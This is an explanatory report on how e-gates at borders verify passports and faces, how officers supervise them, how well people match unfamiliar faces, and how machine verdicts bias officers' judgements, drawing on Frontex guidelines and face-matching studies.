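# Automated border control and e-gates: how officers work with machine decisions, and how to design the human check

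## How an automated border check works and what the officer does

Automated border control (ABC) uses a machine to do most of what an officer does at a passport booth. The traveller lays a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. The machine tests whether the document is genuine, compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored on the passport's chip, and queries border databases. An e-gate is an ABC machine with a barrier that opens when these checks succeed. An officer supervises the gates, usually several at once, and takes over when a check fails.

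E-gates depend on the electronic passport, whose chip holds a photograph of the owner. EU countries had to start issuing such passports by August 2006, and since 2009 theirs have also held two fingerprints, though most European gates compare faces. *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) describes how the machine and the officer should divide the work. Frontex, the EU's border agency, wrote it with officials from countries that were running or testing gates. The guidelines are not binding, and actual practice does not always follow them. According to the guidelines, a gate's main purpose is to get travellers through faster, and security is a condition it must meet.

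### One traveller, step by step

Suppose a Finnish citizen lands in Lisbon and chooses the e-gates. She places the data page of her passport face down on the reader, which photographs it in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. Frontex's technical guidelines (2015) require the software to verify the check digits in the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page and confirm that those lines are fully visible under infrared. The software must also look under ultraviolet for bright paper or traces of glue, which point to tampering. The machine-readable lines also give her nationality and date of birth, which determine whether she may use the gate.

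Next, the reader derives an access key from the printed lines, which it needs to read the chip's contents: her personal data, her photograph, and a signed file listing a digest of each item. A digest is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The gate recalculates the digests, compares them with the list, verifies the signature on the list, and traces the signing certificate back to one that Finland is known to use. The last step matters most because a forger can swap the photograph, recalculate the digests and sign the new list with his own key. Researchers who announced that they had faked an e-passport had often done this. If the passport supports it, the gate also sends the chip a challenge that a copied chip could not answer.

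If all this succeeds, the photograph in the chip is the one the issuing state put there, but it may still be unreliable. Some countries let applicants supply their own picture. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, how an applicant can send in a morph, a single image that blends two people's faces. The passport office signs the morph, the chip passes every test, and either person may resemble the picture closely enough to travel on it.

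The traveller then looks into the camera, which takes ten or more frames a second. Software finds her face, crops it, levels the eyes and passes on the best frame. A face recognition algorithm converts this frame and the chip photograph into two templates, which are long lists of numbers, and calculates a similarity score for them. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system records a match. If not, the system tries again until a timer runs out, so a traveller refused because her face didn't match has usually failed several comparisons.

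Face recognition algorithms don't score matches on a common scale. Grother's slides show the scores that different algorithms gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave it 0.562, a failure on its scale, and a 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave it 6803.72, another strong match. An officer can't interpret a score without knowing the scale and the threshold.

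While this goes on, the system may also look up the traveller or her passport in databases, such as those of wanted persons. If nothing turns up, the barrier opens, and sensors check that nobody follows her through. The steps overlap where possible. Frontex allows about two seconds for photographing the page, up to eight seconds for reading a typical chip and one second for each face comparison.

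### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

At the gate, the machine compares the traveller's live face with the single photograph that the traveller presents. This is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, checks whether a face matches anyone in a database or watch-list.

Verification can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Frontex uses the older terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate", which mean the same thing here. Changing the threshold changes both rates, as a simple example shows.

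A hypothetical gate scores faces from 0 to 100. Ten honest travellers score 58, 66, 71, 77, 82, 85, 88, 90, 93 and 96. Ten impostors, each carrying someone else's passport, score 8, 12, 17, 21, 26, 30, 37, 44, 62 and 73.

| Threshold | Honest travellers refused | FNMR | Impostors accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 70 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

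No threshold removes both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. The algorithm scored the impostor at 73 and the honest traveller at only 58. Raising the threshold enough to reject the impostor would also reject more honest travellers. To lower both error rates at once, the operator needs a better algorithm or better pictures, either of which would reduce the overlap.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) points out that identification needs a higher threshold than verification for the same security. At an FMR of one in a thousand, an impostor has a one in a thousand chance of passing a single comparison. When the algorithm searches a list of 10,000 people at the same threshold, it makes 10,000 comparisons, so roughly ten strangers will match on every search. Reducing this to one false alarm per hundred searches requires an FMR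 of about one in a million.

According to Grother, the owner of the system sets the threshold "to implement a policy", and the officer on duty works with that setting. Frontex advises the border authority to tune the threshold on its own travellers rather than accept the manufacturer's default. This is difficult because the authority cannot tell which travellers at a working gate were impostors, so it cannot count the ones the gate let in. Frontex's solution is to hold the passport photographs of the last ten travellers briefly and anonymously, compare each new live face with them, and record how often the score would have counted as a match. It recommends at least 30,000 such comparisons, which at an FMR of 0.1% would yield about thirty false matches, enough for a usable estimate.

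That estimate is for a fairly easy task, though, because random strangers differ in age, sex and ancestry, while a person who sets out to use another's passport will look for one with a similar face. Published error rates normally apply to impostors who make no such effort. Grother's slides give some idea of the difference, with results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold where the nominal FMR is about one in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same region, who were still not chosen as lookalikes, the rate ranges from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550, depending on the region.

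### How accurate the machines were, and are

The first edition of the guidelines, from Frontex (2011), recommended a false accept rate of 0.1%, with false rejections of no more than 7% at that setting. The 2015 edition kept the 0.1% ceiling on false acceptances and cut the limit on false rejections to 5%. Planners therefore expected the face comparison alone to turn away as many as one honest traveller in 14 under the first edition and one in 20 under the second. Much of the officer's job, as the guidelines describe it, follows from that expectation.

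Face recognition has since improved on those figures. Edakoth and colleagues put its current FNMR below 1% with an FMR below 0.0001%, or one in a million. At those rates, a gate would accept at most a thousandth as many impostors as Frontex's target allowed, and refuse at most a fifth as many genuine travellers as the 2015 limit allowed. Algorithms well below the top of the rankings come close to this performance. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in NIST's continuing test of more than 350 algorithms, the one in 112th place on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million.

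A gate in an arrivals hall will probably do worse than its algorithm did on the test. Face recognition works only within limits of pose, lighting and sharpness, and some countries told Frontex that strong light behind travellers had turned their faces into silhouettes and caused many rejections. According to Grother, even good algorithms still make errors with very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Grother also warns that the algorithm installed in a gate may be many years old. Gates also refuse travellers because of broken chips and database alerts.

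### Gates, kiosks and corridors

E-gates come in several layouts. In some, the traveller completes the passport and face checks at one spot between two doors. In others, the traveller shows the passport at the first door and has the face check inside. In a third layout, a free-standing kiosk checks the passport and face, then takes a fresh biometric or issues a token. A separate gate further on uses that biometric or token to recognise the traveller and opens. The layouts differ little for the officer, because a machine opens the barrier in all of them.

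At a self-service kiosk, the traveller gives data and biometrics to the machine and then walks to a booth, where an officer sees the traveller, the passport and the machine's result before deciding whether to allow entry. These kiosks are useful for visitors who need more than a passport check. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) is a database of the border crossings, faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Its design calls for a facial image and four fingerprints, down from ten fingerprints in the original 2013 proposal, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System*.

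Some gates admit only travellers who have enrolled in a registered traveller programme. The authority vets these frequent travellers in advance, so much of the human scrutiny happens at enrolment, perhaps years before the crossing. A few programmes have used the iris instead of the face to identify travellers.

In a walk-through corridor, cameras capture the traveller's face without requiring them to stop. FastPass, an EU research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 with 27 partners, listed an "on-the-move" check among its aims. *Recommendations for future ABC installations* (Toivonen and Kojo, 2017), the project's closing report, describes trials at Vienna airport, at the port of Piraeus for cruise passengers, and at the Romanian land crossing of Moravita, where travellers stayed in their cars. If the traveller has already provided enough information for the system to link the person walking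 past to a passport, it can verify the face against that passport. Otherwise, it has to search for the face among everyone expected that day, and the chance of a false match rises with the number of people in the search.

### The officer's part

Frontex rules out gates that run with nobody watching, which it calls "cold lines", partly because EU law makes border guards responsible for checking travellers. Frontex divides the human work between two roles.

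The operator sits at a monitoring station, ideally raised above the hall or with camera views of it. He watches the screen, responds to alerts, decides what to do about exceptions and calls on colleagues when a case needs more time. He is also supposed to watch the queue for suspicious behaviour, and except in an emergency he may not leave the post while the gates are in use. The assisting officers work on the floor, where they help travellers who are stuck, deal with those the gate has refused, hold short interviews and escort people to the second line, the separate area where officers carry out longer checks. Frontex observes that officers behind the gates mostly handle refusals, while those in front spend more time helping travellers and watching the queue. Airport staff in coloured vests may also be on hand to explain the machine, but they are not border guards and take no part in the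 decision.

The next step after a refusal depends on the cause. A traveller who fidgets or looks the wrong way gets advice and, if that does not help, goes to a manual booth. Frontex treats a chip that the gate cannot read as a warning sign and recommends a second-line check of the document. A database alert that calls for action also leads to the second line. After a failed face comparison, the operator has discretion. Some systems let operators accept the traveller from the monitoring station, based on what they see on the screen. Otherwise, an officer compares the face and passport in person and sends the traveller to the second line if doubts remain.

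An officer can overrule the machine, but "human in the loop" covers two different arrangements, and much of the misunderstanding about e-gates comes from confusing the two. In one, an officer must approve each case before the traveller can pass, as with a kiosk followed by a booth. In the other, the officer supervises and may intervene, but the machine's decision stands if the officer does nothing. Most e-gates work the second way. Frontex mentions that passage sometimes requires an action by the operator, but in the standard process it describes, the barrier opens automatically when the checks succeed.

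As a result, an officer nearly always looks individually at a traveller the gate refuses, on the screen or face to face, but usually gives one it accepts a glance at a screen at most. The technical guidelines require the monitoring screen to show the overall result of the face comparison for each traveller, and they recommend that it also show the live image and the chip photograph, with further details on request. An attentive operator can therefore compare the two images before the gate lets a traveller through, but the process does not require this, and an operator monitoring several gates could not do it carefully for everyone.

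This means that a false non-match sends an honest traveller to an officer, who can correct the error after some delay, while a false match opens the barrier and looks like any other success on the screen. The threshold therefore affects how many travellers an officer examines, as well as the balance between the two errors.

In an invented but plausible example, 10,000 people use the gates. Ten are impostors who have chosen their passports carefully enough that three of them score above the threshold. With an FNMR of 5%, the limit in Frontex's 2015 guidelines, the gates refuse about 500 honest travellers and seven impostors, and officers examine these people one at a time. With a modern algorithm and an FNMR of 1%, the gates refuse about 100 honest travellers and the same seven impostors. In both cases the gates open for the other three impostors, along with roughly 9,500 or more honest travellers.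 Unless a database flags the passport or their behaviour gives them away, an operator can stop these three only by looking at the right pair of pictures in the few seconds when it would still help, and noticing that they show two different people.

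## How well officers compare faces without a machine

To stop those three impostors, an operator has to decide whether two pictures show the same stranger. People recognise friends and relatives well, even in poor photographs. In an article for The Conversation, psychologists who tested Australian passport officers suggest that this leads people to overrate their skill with faces they don't know.

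*A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, explains why comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. A person's appearance changes with age, expression, lighting, camera angle and lens, so two photographs of one person can look like two people. Different people can also look very alike. Someone who knows a face has learned how much it varies, but has to guess how much a stranger's face does. Wirth's lecture slides (2024) describe an experiment with photographs of university lecturers. Students who knew the lecturers performed almost perfectly, but students who didn't know them performed poorly, as did police officers.

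Psychologists usually measure this ability with pairs of photographs. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people (mismatches), so guessing would score 50%. The average person gets 20% to 30% of the pairs wrong on standard tests (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). One of these tests, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, uses photographs taken minutes apart with different cameras. On a short version of it, the 249 people in Baker and colleagues' first experiment were right about 79% of the same-person pairs and 77% of the mismatches. Their scores fell to 68% and 66% with everyday photographs from different days. People also tend to do worse with faces of an ethnicity other than their own (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*),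 and officers at an international airport see such faces all day.

### Passport officers in Sydney

These figures come mostly from students and online volunteers. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) instead tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. These officers decide on passport applications rather than guard a border, but they routinely compare people with their photographs. They had done the job for eight and a half years on average, and all but three had taken a short course in comparing faces.

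In the first test, 30 officers sat at desks with laptops while 34 students went from desk to desk, each handing over a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number and saw a photograph for ten seconds of either that student or another student who looked similar. The officers refused 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

The test was easier than real passport control in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenters had to pick each lookalike from a varied group of 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor can search more widely for a passport and change their hair or glasses to match the photograph.

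Two years later, 21 of the students supplied a new photograph and a scan of their official photo ID. White and colleagues showed the new photographs to 27 officers and 38 untrained students, next to either an ID photograph or one from two years earlier. Everyone judged 84 pairs with no time limit. Across both groups, people correctly judged 70.9% of the same-person pairs and 89.4% of the mismatches. The officers took much longer than the untrained students but were no more accurate overall. They did better only at matching a new photograph to the same person's official ID, where the students did particularly badly.

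Thirty officers also took the Glasgow test and scored 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance. Years of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. With about 30 officers in each, the tests could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but the correlations were close to zero or slightly negative. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

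### Sensitivity and criterion

In the live test, the officers made more errors by accepting impostors. In the photograph test, people made more errors by refusing genuine pairs. Two measures help to explain the difference. Sensitivity (d′) is how well an observer tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) is how much similarity the observer demands before answering "same person". If H is the share of same-person pairs that the observer calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that the observer calls "same", then:

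d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means the observer leans towards answering "same".

In the live test H was 94% and F was 14%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about −0.2. The photograph test gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.35. These are rough values calculated from group averages, but they show that the photograph test was harder and that people leaned towards answering "different" in it. They may not have become stricter. As a photograph ages, its owner looks less like it but an impostor looks no more like it, so an observer who keeps requiring the same similarity will reject more genuine owners.

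An officer's criterion plays the same role as the machine's threshold. A border authority can set a fixed threshold, but criteria vary between officers and can shift during a day's work.

### Other officers, other results

A German experiment, *An easy game for frauds?* (Wirth and Carbon, 2017), gave a more favourable result. It compared 96 officers of the Federal Police, which guards the country's borders, with 48 people who had no experience of checking passports. Each person judged 192 pairs of a passport photograph and a larger portrait. Half of the officers were fairly new to the job, averaging 5.7 years' service.

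Mueller and colleagues report that these officers did better than the novices, but that longer-serving officers were less accurate than those with shorter service. They suggest that initial training may explain the officers' advantage. The skill could then fade over time, but longer-serving officers also tend to be older, and the correlation can't separate fading skill from age. The German and Australian studies differ on whether officers beat novices, but neither found that accuracy increases with years in the job.

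Results from other workplaces are just as mixed. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, cite a study with a sample of 204 in which passport officers did better than novices, and their advantage grew modestly as the task got harder. Papesh, in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested more than 800 notaries and 70 bank tellers and found them no better than students. A working officer is probably somewhat better than an untrained person at best, and probably still makes many errors.

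### When impostors are rare

Half the pairs in a standard test are mismatches, but almost every traveller at a border matches their document. This matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Papesh and Goldinger demonstrated it for faces in 2014. Mueller and colleagues report that people missed about 25% of mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up 10%. Papesh, writing in Scientific American, gives the second figure as 45%.

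The main explanation is a shift in the criterion, c. An observer with a d′ of 2 and no bias (c = 0) wrongly accepts 16% of mismatches and wrongly refuses 16% of same-person pairs. If c drops to −0.5, wrong acceptances rise to 31% and wrong refusals fall to 7%. Over 1,000 pairs with 100 mismatches, total errors fall from about 159 to 91. The shift makes sense for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, but a border authority cares more about catching impostors.

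Weatherford and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 2,200 people, including bar staff who check IDs and a group of border patrol officers, police, transport security officers and guards. In the second and third experiments, participants compared a video of a person turning their head with the photograph in a US passport. All the groups, including the professionals, missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, and neither experience nor training made a reliable difference. The professionals came from an online panel and reported their own jobs, so the result is weak evidence about border officers in particular.

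Warnings, extra time to reconsider and bursts of frequent mismatches have done little to counter the effect. In an earlier study by Weatherford and other colleagues, *You shall not pass*, telling people whether each answer was right made the effect worse.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, describe the evidence as mixed on whether people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In one series of experiments, people caught as large a share when 2% of the pairs were mismatches as when half were. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, suggest that such results arise when researchers use photographs taken on the same day, because each person then looks much the same in both. Their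 own experiments suggest that expectations also matter. People of ordinary ability who did not know how common mismatches were showed no low-prevalence effect, but the effect appeared in a second experiment, in which 841 people learned the rate in advance. Border officers know that impostors are rare, and the passport photographs they see are often years old, so both conditions for the effect are present.

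*You shall not pass* guesses that fewer than 1% of passengers present a false ID, and argues that laboratory results therefore understate the errors at a real checkpoint. That is plausible, but the paper does not estimate by how much. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that the scale of impostor travel is unknown. An experiment with one mismatch in 1,000 pairs would also be very hard to run, because each participant would have to judge 20,000 pairs to see just 20 mismatches, which takes about 28 hours at five seconds a pair. Participants also don't face the consequences that an officer might for missing a mismatch.

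An e-gate also changes how rare impostors are among the people an officer examines. In the earlier example of 10,000 travellers, ten are impostors and the gate refuses seven of them. If it also refuses 500 honest travellers, impostors make up 1.4% of the refusals. A better algorithm that refuses only 100 honest travellers raises this to 6.5%, close to the 10% in the experiments. Among the roughly 9,900 travellers whom the gate then accepts, only three, or 0.03%, are impostors, so the low-prevalence problem is most severe for an operator watching successful crossings.

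### Time pressure, long sessions and lack of sleep

People with no time limit usually take five or six seconds to decide whether two faces match, according to Hua and colleagues. In one experiment they describe, accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% when they appeared for two seconds or without a limit. In other experiments, people did worse with two seconds than with eight, ten or thirty. The studies used different pictures and time limits, so they don't establish a safe minimum.

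Hua and colleagues also cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control. That is ample time to compare two faces if the officer doesn't spend it on the document, the database and the questions. An operator supervising several e-gates has much less time. Time pressure also affects how far people rely on a machine's advice, which is a separate problem from the loss of accuracy described here.

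Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also report that people become considerably worse at detecting mismatches during a single long session. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced rest nor moving people to another desk kept their accuracy up. Fysh and Bindemann also list sleep deprivation among the things that impair face matching, citing a 2016 experiment by Beattie and colleagues. Airports with night flights need officers to work at night, so some officers will be comparing faces while short of sleep.

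### Who does better

Facial examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations, reliably beat untrained people. UNSW (2015), from White's university, describes a test of 27 examiners. Their advantage was greatest when they had longer to study the images, and they also did better than untrained people with upside-down faces. Turning a face upside down makes it harder to see as a whole, so this result suggests that examiners compare faces part by part. This takes time, and Davis and colleagues note that an examiner may spend hours or even days on one comparison. Hua and colleagues report that examiners also lose accuracy when they see faces for two seconds instead of thirty. Their skill is therefore more useful in the second line than in front of a moving queue.

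Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability at recognising faces, roughly the top 2% of the population. Davis and colleagues found that 317 super-recognisers were clearly more accurate than 452 people of typical ability. But the researchers did not tell participants how rare mismatches were, and the experiment in which participants were told this did not include super-recognisers. So it is unclear whether super-recognisers would resist the low-prevalence effect at a border, where officers know that impostors are rare.

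Ability also varies widely among ordinary staff. Some of the Sydney officers scored 100%, while a significant proportion scored below 70%, which is why White and colleagues favour selecting staff by ability. But Baker and colleagues found that people who were good at accepting same-person pairs were not generally good at rejecting mismatches, and on the test with everyday photographs they tended to be worse at it. Each person's leaning towards "same" or "different" was fairly stable between tests. A single score can therefore mislead, because two officers with the same score may make opposite errors, one holding up honest travellers and the other letting impostors through. Officers may not know which error they tend to make, since Mueller and colleagues found that people have only weak insight into their own performance.

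Short training has achieved little so far. The Sydney course taught officers to divide the face into parts and compare each one, but those who took it did no better than the general population on the Glasgow test. According to Weatherford and colleagues, courses for people who check many faces a day typically last between an hour and five days, and most are not based on research.

Two other methods have shown some benefit. Telling trainees after each pair whether they were right has produced modest gains in some studies. Scientific American's *Can We Improve National Security Using What We Know about Face Recognition?* points out that nobody can give such feedback in real work, because only the traveller knows the right answer. Novices also became more accurate when they rated the similarity of 11 facial features before answering, but this takes too long when travellers are queuing. Davis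 and colleagues found that a shorter version, with three features from the inner part of the face, also raised accuracy.

### What the laboratory tests leave out

An officer at a booth has more evidence than the traveller's face and the passport photograph. In their live test, White and colleagues deliberately kept the students from knowing whether the laptop showed their own photograph, so the students had no reason to act nervously. A real impostor knows the photograph shows someone else, and may hesitate over a date of birth or avoid the officer's eye. The officer can also ask about the journey, have the traveller remove their glasses, or call a colleague.

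The officer can also handle the passport. Weatherford and colleagues treat this as a separate task from comparing faces, and kept the documents in their experiments uniform so that only the faces mattered. Handling the passport can expose a forgery, but it is much less help in catching someone who carries another person's genuine passport. Seeing the photograph in a passport may even do some harm. In experiments by McCaffery and Burton, described in The Psychologist, people were more inclined to answer "same" when one of the photographs appeared in a passport frame.

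None of these experiments measured how many impostors officers catch by asking questions or watching behaviour, so the 14% of fraudulent photographs that the Sydney officers accepted is not an estimate of how many impostors get past a booth. The real figure could be lower because officers have this extra evidence, or higher because photographs at the border are older, lookalikes are better chosen and impostors are much rarer than in the experiments. At an e-gate, officers get most of this evidence only for travellers the gate has refused, because an operator at the monitoring station can't question anyone or handle a passport before the barrier opens.

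## Automation bias: how a machine's verdict shifts an officer's judgement

The passport officers in Sydney had little to judge by except two faces. An e-gate operator also sees the machine's verdict, on the same screen as the two pictures and often before he has looked properly at either. If the verdict sways him, the border authority no longer gets an independent second opinion.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of examining the case oneself, even when the output is wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) adds that people with this bias ignore information that contradicts the machine. Complacency, a different failing, is monitoring a machine less closely because it is usually right.

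Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of e-gates accepting men as women. Suppose a gate opens for a man carrying a woman's passport and the operator doesn't step in. The operator was complacent if he was reading a message and never saw the pictures. If he looked, felt that something was wrong and decided that the machine must be right, he showed automation bias. Had the impostor closely resembled the passport's owner, an operator could have studied both pictures, agreed with the machine and been wrong without complacency or automation bias.

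Counting every error that a person shares with the machine overstates automation bias, because the person would have made some of those errors alone. In one experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people judged pairs of faces before seeing an algorithm's answer. On the pairs that the algorithm got wrong, people had already made the same error about 26% of the time. To measure the bias, an experimenter has to compare people's answers to the same faces with and without the machine's verdict, or with a right verdict and a wrong one.

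### When following the machine is reasonable

Bias is harder to judge when an officer always follows a gate that is right 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 travellers, he makes one error. If he ignored the gate and misjudged 20% of travellers, as an average person does on the easier face-matching tests, he would make about 200. The one error doesn't show that he is biased, because following the gate also gives him 999 right decisions and he has no way of knowing which verdict is wrong.

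But the border authority employs the officer to catch the gate's one error in 1,000. If he agrees with every verdict, overall accuracy stays at 99.9%, the same as with nobody at the monitoring station. To judge how far to trust a green light, he needs to know how often the gate accepts impostors, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a broken gate that opens for everybody is also right 99.9% of the time.

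The officer can't rely only on his own eyes either. In the earlier example of 10,000 travellers, a gate with a modern algorithm accepts three impostors and about 9,900 honest people. An officer with a 20% error rate who stopped everyone he judged to be a different person would catch two or three of the impostors, but also stop about 1,980 honest travellers. When a good machine has declared a match, a sensible officer therefore lowers his criterion (c), the similarity he demands, and overrules the gate only when he is much surer than usual that the faces differ.

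A shift in the criterion is therefore a fault only if it is larger than the machine's record of accuracy justifies, or if the authority is relying on the officer to judge independently of the machine. The experiments below show that a machine's verdicts shift people's answers, but in several of them the "machine" was so inaccurate that its verdicts were hardly worth following.

### Wrong labels in Kent

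Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments at the University of Kent to imitate the work of an e-gate operator. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, each showing a studio portrait next to a student-card photo. Only 15 of the pairs were mismatches. A label in the corner of the screen read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow, much as an operator's display does.

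The researchers set these labels themselves rather than using an algorithm. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers rotated the labels between students so that each pair appeared equally often with each kind of label. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from the labels and not from some pairs being harder than others.

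Participants in the first experiment were told to ignore the labels. Those in the second were told to check each pair carefully, because most labels were right but some were wrong.

| Instruction | Type of pair | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
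| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students couldn't fully ignore the labels. They were eight or nine points less accurate with a wrong label than with a right one, although the difference between a wrong label and an unresolved one was small enough to be due to chance.

Students did worse when checking the labels. When a green "same" appeared on a pair of different people, they noticed the error only 48% of the time. One possible reason is that mismatches were rare, so a wrong "same" label agreed with what the students already expected. A correct "different" label barely helped them compared with an "unresolved" one. These are bad results for e-gates, where the officer's most important task is to notice a false match.

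The third experiment built up students' trust in the labels before introducing wrong ones. For the first 70 pairs, students were told after each answer whether they had been right. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and the last 70 had some. In those last 70, accuracy was lower with a wrong label than with a right one, by 39 percentage points on pairs showing different people and 25 points on same-person pairs.

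The 39-point figure is weak evidence because each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label in the final part. Accuracy in that condition is based on 30 answers, and chance alone could move it by 15 points in either direction. The feedback may also have taught students that "same" was nearly always the right answer. They missed more mismatches overall than students in the other two experiments, and their accuracy on mismatches with an "unresolved" label was as low as 40%. With wrong labels, they did clearly worse than students who had tried to ignore the labels, but the difference from the second experiment could be due to chance. It is reasonable to conclude that trust makes a wrong verdict harder to catch, but not that it lowers accuracy by 39 points.

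The labels were also far less accurate than a gate. In the first two experiments, one verdict in four was wrong, excluding unresolved ones. Students had good reason to distrust the labels and rejected many correct ones, but the wrong ones still influenced them.

### Inattention or a shifted standard

A label could mislead people by drawing their attention away from the faces, so that they compare them less well. Or it could leave their ability to compare faces unchanged but alter how much similarity they require before they call two faces a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, set out to distinguish between these explanations.

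In the study, 376 volunteers at a biometrics test centre in Maryland filled in a paper questionnaire. The analysis covered 343 of them, excluding those who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of strangers on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the pair showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a verdict of "same person" or "different people" on each page. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one verdict and half saw the other, so only half of the verdicts were right overall.

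The researchers counted an answer as "same" if the person expressed any degree of certainty that the pair showed one person. In the table, H and F are again the shares of same-person and different-person pairs that people called "same".

| Verdict on the page | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

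The last two columns follow from the formulas for sensitivity and criterion. With the verdict "same person", z(H) is about 0.58 and z(F) is about −0.67:

d′ = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25

c = −½ [0.58 + (−0.67)] ≈ 0.05

With the verdict "different people", z(H) is about 0.41 and z(F) is about −0.95:

d′ = 0.41 − (−0.95) = 1.36

c = −½ [0.41 + (−0.95)] = 0.27

The small differences from the table come from rounding.

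The verdict "same person" raised both the share of same-person pairs that volunteers recognised (H) and the share of mismatches they wrongly accepted (F), while "different people" lowered both. This is the pattern to expect when people compare faces about equally well but demand less similarity after "same person" and more after "different people". If the verdicts had distracted volunteers, sensitivity (d′) should have dropped and errors of both kinds should have increased, whichever verdict was on the page. For example, if d′ had fallen from 1.39 to 1 with no change in the criterion, H would have fallen from 70% to 63% and F would have risen from 19% to 25%.

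Sensitivity was slightly lower when people saw the verdict "same person" than when they saw no verdict. This may reflect a small loss of attention, but the margins of error overlap. When Howard and colleagues used the whole seven-point scale instead of a single cut-off, they found that the groups were almost equally good at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

The result doesn't rule out inattention at a border. The volunteers saw one pair of faces per page, with no time limit and no other tasks, and most finished within 15 minutes, so they would have had little chance to become complacent. An operator who has watched gates open for two hours may well stop looking at the pictures, and a short questionnaire can't measure how often that happens.

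### A colleague's verdict has the same effect

Some volunteers read that the verdicts came from a computer, and others read that they came from a person. The stated source made almost no difference to the verdicts' effect. Changing the verdict from "different people" to "same person" raised wrong acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when the stated source was a computer and by 8.3 points when it was a person.

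The effect was equal even though more volunteers said they distrusted people than computers. Asked whether they trusted the source to identify someone, 18% answered "no" about another person and 8% answered "no" about a computer. But the shares who answered "yes" were close, at 53% for a person and 56% for a computer, so the difference in trust may have been too small to affect the results. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from an initial answer and adjust too little from it. This can happen whether the answer comes from a person or a computer.

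If that is right, part of what researchers call automation bias has little to do with automation. A second-line officer whose colleague says "I don't think it's him" may be biased in much the same way as an operator who sees a red light.

### Harder faces and warnings about errors

The machine's verdicts influenced people most when they were unsure. According to Howard and colleagues, a verdict could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that two faces belonged to the same person. This suggests that people are likely to rely on the machine more when the faces are harder to compare.

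*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a digital mask to one face in each pair. The first study had 150 participants and again used random verdicts. Without masks, c was 0.21 higher when the verdict was "different people" than when it was "same person", almost the same gap as in the 2020 experiment. With masks, the gap was 0.45. Participants made many more errors with masked faces but were just as confident in their answers. They don't seem to have noticed how much harder the task was or how much more they were relying on the verdict.

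Masks matter less at borders now, but an old passport photograph or bad lighting also gives an officer less information for comparing faces. Although the study tested only masks, it suggests that the machine's verdict will influence officers more in these cases too.

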